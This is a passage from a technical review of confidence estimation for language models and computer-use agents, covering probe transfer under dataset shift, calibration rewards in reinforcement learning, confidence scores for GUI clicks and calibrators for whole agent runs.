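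Some of the failure may come from how the answers were graded automatically. One of the researchers compared 50 pairs of answers from each of three datasets and checked whether the automatic measures preferred the same answer. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the researcher, AlignScore reached 0.84 on two sets of short answers but only 0.32 on news summaries. GPT-5, used as a judge, scored 0.52 on the summaries, though the margins of error are wide with so few pairs. On PubMedQA, AlignScore gave low scores to answers that said only "yes" or "no", so the probe's training labels there partly reflected the form of the answer.

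Stacey and colleagues then changed the marker for the training answers, the test answers or both. The table shows the middle-layer probe's PRR on PubMedQA, again for Llama.

| Training answers marked by | Test answers marked by | Same dataset | Test dataset held out | Different task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | AlignScore | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| AlignScore | GPT-5 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
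| GPT-5 | AlignScore | −0.08 | −0.11 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.46 |

The probe trained on GPT-5's marks falls from 0.69 to below chance when AlignScore marks the same dataset. The questions, answers and activations are unchanged, so this is a pure concept shift, and it hurts the probe more than moving to another dataset with the same judge. With GPT-5 as judge throughout, the probe transfers much better than the AlignScore results suggest. The claim that probes are useless on longer answers from new datasets therefore depends heavily on AlignScore, which is a questionable measure. Probes still get worse on new datasets when GPT-5 is the judge, with PRR dropping by a third or more.

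The choice of judge matters less for short answers. When GPT-5 marked the test answers, the middle-layer probe's average fell from 0.68 on its own dataset to 0.55 with the test dataset held out, and to between 0.31 and 0.48 under larger shifts.

### Choices that helped a probe transfer

Some choices that hardly matter on familiar data make a large difference under shift. The table gives the average PRR over six language models on SciQ, TriviaQA and PubMedQA.

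| Activations used | Same dataset | Test dataset held out | Different task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer, averaged over the answer's tokens | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Last layer, averaged over the answer's tokens | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Middle layer, last token only | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.08 |

A developer who tested only on familiar data would see a difference of 0.02 to 0.04 and might reasonably ignore it. Many earlier papers used the last layer. The middle layer may do better because the last layer mainly serves to choose the next token, so its activations depend more on the wording of a particular dataset, but Stacey and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

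Larger probes transferred no better than small ones. Quadrupling the training data raised the PRR of the middle-layer probe from 0.59 to 0.62 on familiar data and from 0.30 to 0.32 after a change of task, which is well within the variation between random starts. This fits the two-feature example, where more data from the same source couldn't show which feature would keep working.

Stacey and colleagues also developed Hybrid Back-Off, which relies less on the probe as an answer gets further from the training data. It ranks answers by a weighted average of the probe's score and the sequence probability. The weight on the sequence probability is R + 0.5, capped at 1, where R is roughly the share of training answers that lie closer to the center of the training data than the new answer does. The method therefore ignores the probe when an answer is further out than half of the training answers.

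On short answers from Llama, the method scored 0.66 on the same dataset, 0.61 with the test dataset held out and 0.57 under the three larger shifts. The last score equals that of sequence probability, because under those shifts the method had stopped using the probe and relied on sequence probability alone. This fallback protects well against a bad probe as long as the fallback itself works. On long answers it is no better than chance, and the method scored only 0.20 on Llama's familiar data, where the probe alone scored 0.32. The method also needs the whole test set in advance to compute its ranks, so a developer would have to modify it to score answers as they arrive.

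### Features that carry less detail

In a June 2026 study, Srey and colleagues kept the probe linear and varied its input features. They compared 19 sets of features on seven datasets of short-answer, yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. For Qwen-3-8B, average AUROC on datasets the probe hadn't trained on was as follows.

| Features | New dataset, same format | New dataset, different format |
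|---|---|---|
| Activations averaged over layers and tokens | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Last-layer activations at the last token | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Lookback ratio | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Internal variance | 0.76 | 0.75 |

The lookback ratio is the share of the model's attention that goes to the question instead of to the answer written so far. Internal variance consists of three numbers: the average entropy of the token probabilities and two measures of how much the layers differ in their representation of the answer. One measure scales each layer's activations to length 1, averages them across layers, and subtracts the length of that average from 1. The result is 0 if the activations all point in the same direction and close to 1 if they largely cancel out.

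A probe on three numbers has four values to fit, while a probe on raw activations has thousands. The smaller probe has less opportunity to learn quirks of the training set, which probably explains why it scores lower within a format but more consistently across formats. In-domain results averaged over five models show the same trade-off, with an AUROC of 0.83 for averaged activations and 0.76 for internal variance.

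There are reasons for caution about adopting internal variance. Four of the six researchers had proposed its two layer measures in an earlier paper, so they were testing their own idea. When they repeated the transfer test on Gemma-3-12B, the order of the features changed substantially and no single feature dominated. They also found that probes using one layer measure alone sometimes ranked the same test answers in nearly opposite orders, depending on the training dataset, so the reversal in the two-feature example can happen with a single feature too.

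Token probabilities held up well in ProbeDrift but had an AUROC of only 0.57 when Srey and colleagues tested them across formats. The difference may come from averaging. Stacey and colleagues used the probability of the whole answer, whereas Srey and colleagues averaged over its tokens. In multiple-choice answers, some tokens are fixed words such as "Answer", whose probabilities are weak evidence of correctness. On SciQ, Stacey and colleagues found a PRR of 0.58 for the whole answer's probability and 0.20 for a version that corrects for length. The good result for token probabilities therefore applies to short answers scored as a whole and may not extend to other formats.

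Srey and colleagues also tried a larger jump. They trained probes on about 7,000 marked benchmark answers and applied them to individual factual claims in longer texts about people, cities, films and other subjects. These are average AUROCs for Qwen-3-8B on the eight subject sets outside the biographies that they used for training in the first row:

| Signal | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Last-layer probe, trained on 256 claims from biographies | 0.62 |
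| Last-layer probe, trained on benchmark answers | 0.58 |
| Internal variance probe, trained on benchmark answers | 0.68 |
| Best benchmark-trained probe | 0.69 |
| Token entropy, no training | 0.68 |

The first probe had an AUROC of 0.78 on further claims from the biographies it was trained on, 16 points higher than on other subjects. The best benchmark-trained probe did as well as token entropy, which needs no labels. On Gemma and Llama, the best trained and untrained signals were also within about a point of each other, so developers would have gained little from the labelling and training.

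Training a probe on the target data is more promising. On the benchmarks, performance reached a useful level after 128 to 256 marked answers, and gains beyond that were modest for the stronger features. A probe that doesn't transfer can therefore be replaced using a few hundred marked answers. The new probe may not need access to the model that wrote the answer. When Srey and colleagues fed Qwen-3-8B's claims to the smaller Qwen-3-4B and probed the smaller model's activations, the best average AUROC was again 0.69. But the choice of reading model matters, since one feature's AUROC fell to 0.44 with Gemma.

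Most of this evidence is about discrimination, but Srey and colleagues also measured calibration. On familiar data, average ECE was already 0.15 for internal variance and about 0.22 for raw activations, though their test sets had only around 200 answers each, which inflates ECE somewhat. Under transfer, the features that ranked answers best were not necessarily the best calibrated, so a developer who picks a probe by AUROC has to check its calibration separately.

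### Rewarding a model for the right number

The alternative to a probe is to train the model to state a confidence that matches its success rate. Developers of reasoning models already use reinforcement learning on problems that a program can check, such as mathematics, and give the model a reward for each correct answer. They can add a penalty based on the Brier score. Let q be the model's true chance of being right and s the confidence it states. The average penalty is

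$$\mathbb{E}[(s-Y)^2]=q(s-1)^2+(1-q)s^2=(s-q)^2+q(1-q).$$

The last term doesn't depend on s, so the average penalty is smallest when s = q. If q = 0.7, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 0.7, 0.25 for stating 0.9, and 0.30 for stating 1. A penalty with this property is called a proper scoring rule. The plain distance |s − Y| lacks this property and would train the model to exaggerate, since its average for the same q is 0.42 for stating 0.7 but only 0.30 for stating 1.

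The squared penalty alone has a loophole. A model that states the truth still pays q(1 − q), which is zero when q is zero, so it can escape the penalty by answering nonsense and stating 0% confidence. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, keep a reward for correct answers for this reason. So does RLCR, a method that Damani and colleagues introduced in 2025, whose reward is

$$R=Y-(s-Y)^2.$$

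If the model's stated confidence equals q, its probability of being correct, its average reward is q − q(1 − q) = q². This rises with q, so the model gets more reward for answering correctly as well as for stating its confidence accurately.

RLCR has the model state its confidence after answering. In *Confidence Before Answering*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) have it state its confidence first, which takes only about ten tokens and lets a user stop before paying for a long answer. But with this order, applying RLCR's reward to the whole response would weaken the incentive to answer correctly when stated confidence is low. Once the model has stated confidence s, a right answer earns it 2s more than a wrong one, so if it has stated 0, it gains nothing by being right. Their method, CoCA, avoids this by rewarding the confidence tokens only for calibration and the answer tokens only for correctness.

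CoCA also compares the stated confidence with the success rate over a group of attempts at the same question, instead of with a single outcome. Finlay and colleagues argue that this target is right only for confidence stated before the answer. Their method, CALIBER, trains the model to state its confidence both before and after answering. Suppose the model solves a problem in six of ten attempts. Before it starts, 0.6 is the best estimate. After it finishes, a group target would still pull its confidence toward 0.6 whether the solution was right or wrong, which would train the model to ignore what it had just written.

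Choosing the wrong target is a more serious mistake after an answer than before one. Before an answer, a single outcome has the same average as the group's success rate, so by the formula above both targets have the same optimum. Using a single outcome there is mainly inefficient, because it gives a noisier signal. After an answer, the two targets have different optima, so training on the group's success rate is an error.

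As with pretraining, the penalty is computed only on training questions, so this mathematics doesn't apply to other questions. Even on the training questions, a model can get a good reward by using a shortcut. For example, a model that solves 90% of short mathematics problems and 30% of long ones could learn to state 90% confidence on short problems and 30% on long ones. It would be calibrated on each group. But trivia questions are also short, so it would state 90% confidence on them too, whether or not it knew the answers. Training on more varied questions reduces the reward for such a shortcut, but a proper scoring rule can't rule it out.

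### Mathematics training tested on facts and science

Training on mathematics has improved calibration on other subjects. Li and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models on mathematics alone and tested them on mathematics, code and factual questions. For the 3-billion-parameter model, ECE fell from 0.54 to 0.09 on mathematics and from 0.66 to 0.14 on factual questions. They report the same general pattern when they trained on code or used a Llama model.

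However, the model was very badly calibrated to begin with. If its original error of 0.66 on factual questions was all overconfidence, it answered at most 34% of them correctly, and it could have reduced the error a great deal just by learning to state low confidence for every answer. Giving every answer the same low confidence would not help anyone choose which answers to check. But Li and colleagues report that CoCA generally did well on AUROC too, so lower confidence probably doesn't fully explain the improvement.

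Finlay and colleagues started with better competition. They retrained several earlier combinations of confidence position and target under the same conditions, so that differences in the training algorithm wouldn't decide the result. On BigMathDigits, a mathematics test, CALIBER's ECE for a 7-billion-parameter model was 52.5% lower than that of the best method with a single confidence statement. The results on other subjects were more mixed:

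| Test | Subject | CALIBER's result |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Hard science questions | Best ECE and Brier score |
| TriviaQA | Trivia | Best ECE and Brier score |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions selected for difficulty | Competitive, not best |

Matching each statement to its own target reduced calibration error on all three. These comparisons are with other trained models, so they show which training method transfers best, not how much calibration any of them loses outside mathematics. The main claim for the new subjects is also about ECE and the Brier score, and the Brier score can improve through better calibration alone. On a larger, 30-billion-parameter model, CALIBER had the best ECE on mathematics but was only competitive on Brier score and AUROC.

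Li and colleagues also compared CoCA with a probe, which improved calibration on mathematics but not consistently on code and factual questions. This is limited evidence that trained verbalized confidence transfers better than probes, because the probe had to predict success before the model had answered. Stacey and colleagues found that activations from the question transfer worse than activations from the answer. After a change of task, PRR averaged 0.04 for question tokens and 0.25 for answer tokens. A middle-layer probe on the finished answer would have been a stronger baseline, although it could only run after the model had answered.

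The two lines of work also use different metrics. ProbeDrift shows probes losing discrimination, while the most striking results for confidence training are reductions in ECE. Both results could hold even if the two methods transferred equally well, because training that corrects a large, general overconfidence can improve calibration on a new subject without making the model better at identifying which answers are wrong. To find out which method transfers better, someone would have to build both signals from the same model and training questions, then report AUROC and ECE for each on the same new subjects.

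Ideally, researchers whose own methods aren't being compared would run that test. Li and colleagues tested their own training methods, as did Finlay and colleagues, and the features that worked best across formats in Srey and colleagues' study came partly from their own earlier work. Stacey and colleagues proposed Hybrid Back-Off, but their main comparison is more neutral because someone else had developed the best probe in it and the untrained baseline beat nearly everything. All of these experiments used models with 30 billion parameters or fewer.

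## Confidence in single clicks on unfamiliar interfaces

Many agents operate software through screenshots. At each step, the model receives a screenshot and an instruction such as "open the layers panel", and outputs the coordinates of a click. Researchers call this GUI (graphical user interface) grounding. They draw a box around the right button or menu in advance, and a click is correct if it lands inside the box. This avoids the marking problems that made the probe results on long answers hard to interpret, because nobody has to judge what an answer means.

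*Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) introduced ARGUS, a broad comparison of confidence methods on this task. It covers 27 methods on four open-weight models and eight on three closed models, using four sets of screenshots. ScreenSpot-v2 has 1,272 tasks on everyday phone, web and desktop screens. ScreenSpot-Pro has 1,581 tasks in 23 professional programs, such as Photoshop and AutoCAD. OSWorld-G and UI-Vision also show desktop software, and finding the right element in UI-Vision takes more reasoning. The table gives the share of correct clicks.

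| Model | ScreenSpot-v2 | ScreenSpot-Pro | OSWorld-G | UI-Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 88% | 27% | 34% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 93% | 45% | 54% | 28% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 88% | 41% | 51% | 21% |
| POINTS-GUI-G-8B | 96% | 58% | 66% | 53% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87% | 37% | 67% | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45% | 34% | 36% | 37% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45% | 31% | 31% | 44% |

If Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave every click a confidence of 0.88, that confidence would be about right on everyday screens but 61 percentage points too high in professional software.

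The closed models' figures depend heavily on the test procedure. Kumar and colleagues gave each model one look and no tools. GPT-5.4 gets 85% on ScreenSpot-Pro when it can crop and zoom, compared with 37% in their test. Gemini 3.1 Pro mixed two coordinate scales in about a tenth of its clicks, and the scoring program rejected those. *SafeGround* (Wang, Fan and Wang, 2026) measured 53% on ScreenSpot-Pro for the older Gemini 3 Pro, compared with the newer model's 31% in ARGUS. The right level of confidence can change even when the screens stay the same, as with the two harnesses for GPT-5.6-luna.

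### Adapting the signals to a point

Models usually write coordinates as text, so token probabilities are still available. But most of the tokens in a response may be reasoning, brackets and field names, which have little to do with where the click lands.

Measuring agreement between clicks requires a rule for when two clicks count as the same. Kumar and colleagues sampled five extra clicks and counted two clicks as the same if they were within 50 pixels of each other. One of their signals is the share of samples that agree with the main click. Fifty pixels may fit inside one large button on a phone but can span several icons in a dense toolbar, so the same agreement score can mean different things on different screens. Other variants of this method reword the instruction or add noise to the screenshot and check whether the click moves.

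The probes work as they do on text. One is a logistic regression on the model's last-layer activations, and another, SAPLMA, is a small neural network. A related method measures how far the activations are from those of correct clicks. Verbalized confidence is a number the model states with its click or in a second exchange.

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *How Many Pixels Is a Digit Worth?*, designed a signal specifically for coordinates. An error of one in the hundreds digit moves the click 100 units, probably onto another element, while an error in the units digit moves it by 1. Their method, Place-Aware Coordinate Entropy (PACE), computes the entropy H of the model's probabilities at each digit and weights it by place value. For one three-digit coordinate, the confidence is

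$$c=-\frac{100\,H_{\text{hundreds}}+10\,H_{\text{tens}}+H_{\text{units}}}{111}.$$

The full score averages over both coordinates in the same way. In one example from the statistics program Stata, the agent EvoCUA-8B made a correct click with an entropy of 0.19 at the hundreds digit and 2.29 at the units digit. For a wrong click, the figures were 2.06 and 0.27. Averaging all the digits equally gives the correct click a higher entropy (1.41) than the wrong one (0.92), while PACE's weighted averages of 0.35 and 1.90 correctly rank the wrong click as more uncertain.

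On ScreenSpot-Pro, PACE had AUROCs of 0.857, 0.790 and 0.900 for three agents, compared with 0.847, 0.759 and 0.876 for unweighted digit entropy. So the weights help a little, but much of PACE's performance comes from restricting the signal to the digits.

The weights are valid only if a digit always represents the same distance, which isn't true for some models when the screen changes. Qwen2.5-VL-32B gives coordinates in pixels whose scale varies with the image, and the weighting slightly lowered its AUROC. On a phone screen 2,100 pixels tall, the thousands digit is almost always the same, so it should get almost no weight. Li and colleagues gained 0.02 in AUROC over equal weights when they gave that digit its full weight, and 0.06 when they ignored it.

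### One signal on two interfaces

Li and colleagues also report how average token confidence changes between everyday and professional screens. This comparison is the most direct evidence on calibration here, because nobody fitted anything to either dataset.

| | ScreenSpot-v2 | ScreenSpot-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-UI-8B: correct clicks | 94.5% | 49.4% |
| MAI-UI-8B: average token confidence | 0.952 | 0.939 |
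| MAI-UI-8B: AUROC of PACE | 0.596 | 0.790 |
| EvoCUA-8B: correct clicks | 91.0% | 35.2% |
| EvoCUA-8B: average token confidence | 0.875 | 0.833 |
| EvoCUA-8B: AUROC of PACE | 0.803 | 0.857 |

From ScreenSpot-v2 to ScreenSpot-Pro, MAI-UI-8B's accuracy falls by 45 points, but its average confidence falls by only about 1 point. Its ECE on ScreenSpot-Pro is therefore at least 0.445. A developer who checked only the averages on ScreenSpot-v2 would have seen a gap of 0.007 between confidence and accuracy, and probably decided that the confidence needed no correction.

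The ranking didn't collapse in the same way. Average token confidence still had an AUROC of 0.723 for MAI-UI-8B on ScreenSpot-Pro. PACE ranked clicks better on the professional screens than on the everyday ones for all eight agents that Li and colleagues tested. Similarly, in ARGUS, average token entropy, which also needs no training, had its lowest AUROC on ScreenSpot-v2 for all four open-weight models. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it was 0.741 there and 0.839 on ScreenSpot-Pro.

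The higher AUROC on ScreenSpot-Pro may have causes other than unfamiliar software. AUROC also depends on how much the tasks differ in difficulty, and ScreenSpot-Pro may contain a wider range. The few errors on everyday screens may also be harder to catch, because the model misreads the instruction and clicks squarely on the wrong button. None of these datasets is certain to be new to the models, so the results show what happens on harder and different-looking screens, which aren't necessarily unfamiliar.

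Some confidence signals fail on particular benchmarks. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the number of clusters among the sampled clicks had an AUROC of 0.73 on ScreenSpot-v2 and 0.77 on OSWorld-G, but 0.505 on ScreenSpot-Pro, which is close to chance. Several other sampling methods also fell to about 0.5 on ScreenSpot-Pro. Perhaps the five sampled clicks nearly always agreed, or nearly always disagreed, which would leave these methods little basis for ranking predictions by confidence.

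### Whether the best method stays the best

Kumar and colleagues tested whether the best method in one setting, meaning one model on one dataset, is also a good choice in another. They ranked the methods by AUROC within each setting and compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and around 0 for unrelated ones.

| Comparison | Pairs | Average correlation |
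|---|---|---|
| Any two open-weight settings | 120 | 0.705 |
| Same open-weight model, different dataset | 24 | 0.79 |
| Same dataset, different open-weight model | 24 | 0.69 |
| Any two closed-model settings | 66 | 0.127 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B and a closed model, same dataset | 12 | 0.08 |

Probes and distance-based methods ranked first in 13 of the 16 open-weight settings. The last row compares the rankings of the eight methods that work on both kinds of model, so it excludes probes and distance-based methods, which need activations.

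Comparing only eight methods makes the correlations noisier, but that doesn't explain the drop, because the same eight methods still had an average correlation of 0.616 among the open-weight models on matching datasets. The 12 correlations with closed models ranged from −0.76 to 0.88, and the 95% confidence interval for their average was −0.22 to 0.37. A developer therefore has little reason to choose a method for GPT-5.4 based on tests with Qwen.

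Verbalized confidence varied the most. It was generally weak on the open-weight models but came first in six of the 12 closed-model settings. Its AUROC was 0.966 for Gemini on ScreenSpot-v2, where 148 clicks got essentially zero confidence and 2% of them were right. The other 125 averaged about 0.94, and 95% of them were right. Kumar and colleagues consider this a genuine signal, but it's odd for a frontier model to report almost no confidence in over half its clicks on everyday screens. If many of those zeros came from failures to produce a usable click, the signal would be much less helpful for catching ordinary mistakes.

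The correlation of 0.79 between datasets measures how consistently the methods rank, not whether confidence transfers to a new interface. Suppose methods A, B and C have AUROCs of 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 on everyday screens and 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60 in professional software. The order is the same, so the correlation is 1. But if A is a probe, ARGUS would have retrained it on labeled clicks from the professional software. Even if the original probe ranked those clicks no better than chance, as some probes did on new text datasets, the correlation would still be 1. Kumar and colleagues leave testing a trained probe in a different setting for later work.

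The same limit applies to the probabilities, because the isotonic curve that converts scores to probabilities was fitted to 20% of the clicks in a setting and ECE was measured on the other 80%. A low ECE would show that a developer can calibrate the score with data from the same setting, but not that a curve fitted to ScreenSpot-v2 clicks works in Photoshop.

Even with local data, probes and distance-based methods still had an ECE above 0.40 on some OSWorld-G settings with low accuracy. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to extreme scores and small calibration samples. The probe and its curve also seem to learn from the same clicks, which may be another cause. A probe with thousands of inputs can separate a few hundred training clicks perfectly, in which case the curve learns to output only 0 and 1. The ECE on new clicks then equals the probe's error rate.

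### Setting a threshold for execution

An agent needs a rule for using its confidence, for example to decide which clicks to execute and which to send to a person or a stronger model. SafeGround and PACE lead to different rules.

SafeGround samples ten clicks and divides the screen into 14-pixel squares. It joins neighboring squares that received enough clicks into regions, then calculates each region's share p of the support. The uncertainty score is

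$$U=0.6\,\Bigl(1-\sum_i p_i^2\Bigr)+0.2\,E+0.2\,A,$$

where E is the entropy of the shares, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and A measures how close the second region comes to the first. If six clicks fall in one square and four in a distant one, the three parts are 0.48, 0.97 and 0.67, so U is 0.62. If all ten fall in the same square, U is 0.02.

Wang and colleagues then choose a cutoff using clicks with known outcomes. The user sets a limit on the share of executed clicks that may be wrong. For each possible cutoff, Wang and colleagues count the errors among the clicks below it and calculate a 95% upper bound on the true error rate. They keep the loosest cutoff whose bound is within the user's limit. For example, if 25 of 100 clicks are wrong, the bound is about 33%, so the cutoff meets a 34% limit.

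Strictly, this bound holds only for a cutoff chosen in advance. The procedure tries every cutoff on the same clicks, which makes it more likely that a bad cutoff will pass by chance, and it doesn't correct for that. In the tests on ScreenSpot-Pro, however, the average error rate stayed below the limit.

The limits were loose. The strictest in the main results was 34%, and for one of the six models, GTA1-7B, no cutoff could meet a limit below 46%. Sending uncertain clicks to Gemini 3 Pro was more useful in practice. With the 34% limit, Holo1.5-7B and Gemini together got 58.7% of clicks right, compared with 52.4% for Holo1.5-7B alone and 53.3% for Gemini alone.

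Wang and colleagues split ScreenSpot-Pro at random 100 times, so the calibration and test clicks come from the same mix of 23 programs. Holding out whole programs would have been a better test of unfamiliar software. With random splits, the guarantee applies only to the average over that mix. Someone who uses only one of the harder programs may see more errors than the limit allows, and there is no bound on errors for a program outside the dataset.

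PACE has no calibration set and doesn't give a probability. Li and colleagues test it by skipping a fixed share of clicks, starting with the least confident. They don't fit anything to particular programs, so the scores on two datasets are fair evidence of how well PACE ranks clicks by confidence. However, they don't describe a test that separates unfamiliar programs from familiar ones.

Skipping the same share of clicks can leave very different error rates on different interfaces. With EvoCUA-8B, skipping 30% of clicks prevented 72% of the wrong ones on the everyday screens of ScreenSpot-v2 and 56% on the professional screens of ScreenSpot-Pro. Before any were skipped, about 9% of all its clicks were wrong on ScreenSpot-v2. Li and colleagues' other figures imply that about 44% of the ranked clicks were wrong on ScreenSpot-Pro, which is fewer than the model's overall accuracy suggests, probably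 because the ranking test kept only clicks in the expected format. Of the clicks the agent still executes, roughly 4% would be wrong on ScreenSpot-v2 and 28% on ScreenSpot-Pro.

The two scores have been compared once, by Li and colleagues on ScreenSpot-Pro. SafeGround's combined score got AUROCs of 0.704, 0.683 and 0.802 for the three agents, well below PACE's, and took about ten times the compute. Li and colleagues were testing their own method, PACE, though, and applied both scores to the model's single most likely click. Wang and colleagues draw the click at random from the ten samples, which may suit SafeGround's score better. SafeGround also has the advantage of working on closed models, since it needs only the clicks.

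### Regions around a click

Conformal prediction can give a region of the screen instead of a probability. Kumar and colleagues measured the distance between each calibration click and the center of its target, then took the 90th percentile of those distances as a radius. A disk of that radius around a new click should contain the target's center about 90% of the time.

The disks were often too large to use. On ScreenSpot-v2, the open-weight models needed radii of 132 to 269 pixels for 90% coverage. On ScreenSpot-Pro, they needed 833 to 1,547 pixels, giving disks with a quarter to nine tenths of the area of a 4K screen. Scaling the radius by an uncertainty score helped somewhat. For POINTS-GUI-G-8B on OSWorld-G, it cut the average radius from 743 pixels to 481.

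These radii also show that a disk calibrated on everyday screens wouldn't transfer to professional ones. The largest radius on ScreenSpot-v2 is less than a third of the smallest on ScreenSpot-Pro, so a disk calibrated on ScreenSpot-v2 would contain the target's center less than 90% of the time on ScreenSpot-Pro. Part of the difference comes from larger screens, but a radius fixed in pixels doesn't adjust for screen size. Kumar and colleagues calibrated and tested each disk on the same dataset, so it is unclear how far coverage would fall.

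They do report one loss of coverage, for Gemini on ScreenSpot-Pro, and attribute it to a mismatch between calibration and test clicks. A simpler possible explanation is that their formula sets the radius at the plain percentile, while the conformal guarantee requires a slightly larger radius. With 60 calibration clicks, the 90th percentile is the 54th smallest distance, which covers a new click 54/61 of the time, or 88.5%. There would be 60 calibration clicks if this test used 300 clicks, as their subset for Gemini on ScreenSpot-v2 did.

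| Target coverage | Measured coverage | Expected from 60 clicks and no mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 92.6% | 93.4% |
| 90% | 88.4% | 88.5% |
| 80% | 79.5% | 78.7% |

The match is close enough that the shortfall may have little to do with distribution shift. Whatever the cause, the losses of 0.5 to 2.4 points arose within one model and one dataset, so they are a poor guide to how much coverage an agent would lose in new software.

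### A correct click in a failing run

All of these tests give the model the right instruction and the right screen. If the instruction is "click Delete" and the model clicks the Delete button, the click is correct, even if the user had asked the agent to archive the file. A confidence of 0.99 in that click would be justified, but it couldn't be used to predict that the run was about to fail, because the mistake was in the plan and the confidence applies only to the click.

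A run also contains many clicks, and multiplying their confidences doesn't give the run's chance of success, as the coin-flip example showed. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested whether skipping uncertain clicks helps an agent finish long tasks.

Wrong clicks also differ in how much harm they do. In ARGUS, the same method was best at both separating right clicks from wrong ones and ranking wrong clicks by distance from the target in only two of the 16 open-weight settings. Distance is a crude measure of harm, since a near miss may do nothing or may hit a neighboring button that sends a payment. Kumar and colleagues advise against automatically approving high-confidence clicks in financial or medical work, or when deleting files.

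## Confidence in whole agent runs when the task, environment or agent changes

Confidence in a whole run has to account for the plan, every click and whatever the tools return. The confidence agents state is often far too high, even when their environment has not changed. Kaddour and colleagues had three models estimate the chance that coding agents built on those same models would succeed. The table gives the average estimate at different points in the run.

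| Model | A quarter of the way | Three quarters of the way | After the run | Actual success rate | AUROC after the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67% | 47% | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 67% | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 17% | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

The Gemini agents predicted they would succeed 77% of the time but succeeded 22% of the time. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed runs were 0.7 or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful runs were below 0.3.

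Claude's estimate was 10 points too low three-quarters of the way through the run and 34 points too high once the patch was finished. The mid-run drop in confidence did little to identify failures, because confidence fell by similar amounts in runs that succeeded. Calibration can therefore depend heavily on when the agent is asked, and a fair comparison between two environments requires asking at the same point in the run.

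The wording of the request also affects calibration. When Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewing models to look for bugs, ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. GPT lowered its estimates by about the same amount for good patches (0.11) and bad ones (0.12), which makes its overall confidence more accurate but doesn't help distinguish good patches from bad ones. Claude lowered its estimates by 0.08 for good patches and 0.16 for bad ones, which would also help distinguish them, though with 100 tasks that difference could be chance.

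These results are a baseline, not a measure of shift, because the study didn't compare familiar code with unfamiliar code. If an agent has an ECE of 0.4 on a new website, the newness of the site may not be the cause. Longer tasks could also produce an ECE that high, if success falls with length and stated confidence doesn't.

### Moving a calibrator or retraining it

Researchers use "transfer" for two different tests. Suppose a developer has fitted a calibrator to an agent's runs in an online shop. The developer can move it, applying it unchanged to runs on an airline's site, or retrain it, collecting labeled runs there and fitting a new calibrator by the same method.

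Good results after retraining show that the method works on both sites when outcomes from both are available. They are not evidence of how well it works on the first day on the airline's site, before anyone knows which runs succeeded. The same applies to agents trained to state their own confidence. Testing whether their calibration transfers requires running them in a new environment without retraining them there.

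Papers don't always distinguish between refitting a calibrator for each model and reusing one across models. Zhang and colleagues report that their calibrator helps with six language models and two agent frameworks, but they appear to have fitted a separate calibrator for each. If so, their results don't show whether a calibrator fitted to one model's runs works on another's.

### New tasks

Zhang and colleagues moved calibrators between tasks. Their method, Holistic Trajectory Calibration, is a logistic regression on 48 features of a run's token probabilities. The agents wrote Python code and could search the web. The table covers the reduced version, which drops features that contribute little, and compares it with a calibrator trained on the target dataset.

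| Fitted on | Applied to | ECE, moved | ECE, trained on target | AUROC, moved | AUROC, trained on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | HotpotQA | 0.070 | 0.082 | 0.732 | 0.729 |
| SimpleQA | StrategyQA | 0.064 | 0.055 | 0.681 | 0.665 |
| SimpleQA | GPQA | 0.304 | 0.102 | 0.629 | 0.706 |
| MMLU-Pro | MATH500 | 0.081 | 0.048 | 0.792 | 0.816 |
| MMLU-Pro | StrategyQA | 0.028 | 0.055 | 0.689 | 0.665 |
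| MMLU-Pro | HLE | 0.504 | 0.031 | 0.645 | 0.644 |

HotpotQA questions require facts from several documents, and StrategyQA questions are yes-or-no with unstated intermediate steps. MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects, MATH500 contains competition mathematics problems, and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) consists of questions that are hard even for experts.

Moving the calibrator did little or no harm in four of the six cases. On HLE, its ranking of runs held up, but its probabilities became useless. The Brier score rose from 0.090 to 0.349, an increase of 0.259, which is close to the square of 0.504 (0.254). An error of about 50 percentage points on nearly every run would produce this pattern. The agents probably succeeded on about a tenth of the HLE tasks, since a constant forecast of 0.1 would then have a Brier score of 0.09. If so, the moved calibrator gave them an average confidence of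 about 0.6.

On GPQA, the ranking of runs got worse as well. The full 48-feature version did even worse there, with an ECE of 0.435 and an AUROC of 0.587. Using the final step's raw token probabilities without a calibrator would have been slightly better (0.424 and 0.614). A likely reason is that different features predict failure on the two datasets. On GPQA, the useful features mostly described the first and last steps of the run, while on SimpleQA they were spread more evenly. A regression fitted to SimpleQA therefore has the wrong weights for GPQA, much like the probe that learned to associate short answers with correctness.

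Zhang and colleagues also plotted the runs by their features. HotpotQA's runs overlapped with SimpleQA's, and GPQA's lay apart, consistent with the results. But HLE's runs lay close to MMLU-Pro's, even though moving between those two datasets produced the worst ECE of all. The researchers attribute this to the difference between multiple-choice and open-ended reasoning. Concept shift is a simpler explanation, since the token probabilities look similar on both datasets but the agent fails far more often on HLE. In that case, inspecting the features could not have predicted the poor calibration.

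In their most ambitious test, Zhang and colleagues fitted one calibrator to 3,448 runs from seven datasets, then applied it to GAIA. GAIA's 165 tasks often need long plans, several tools, and real documents and websites.

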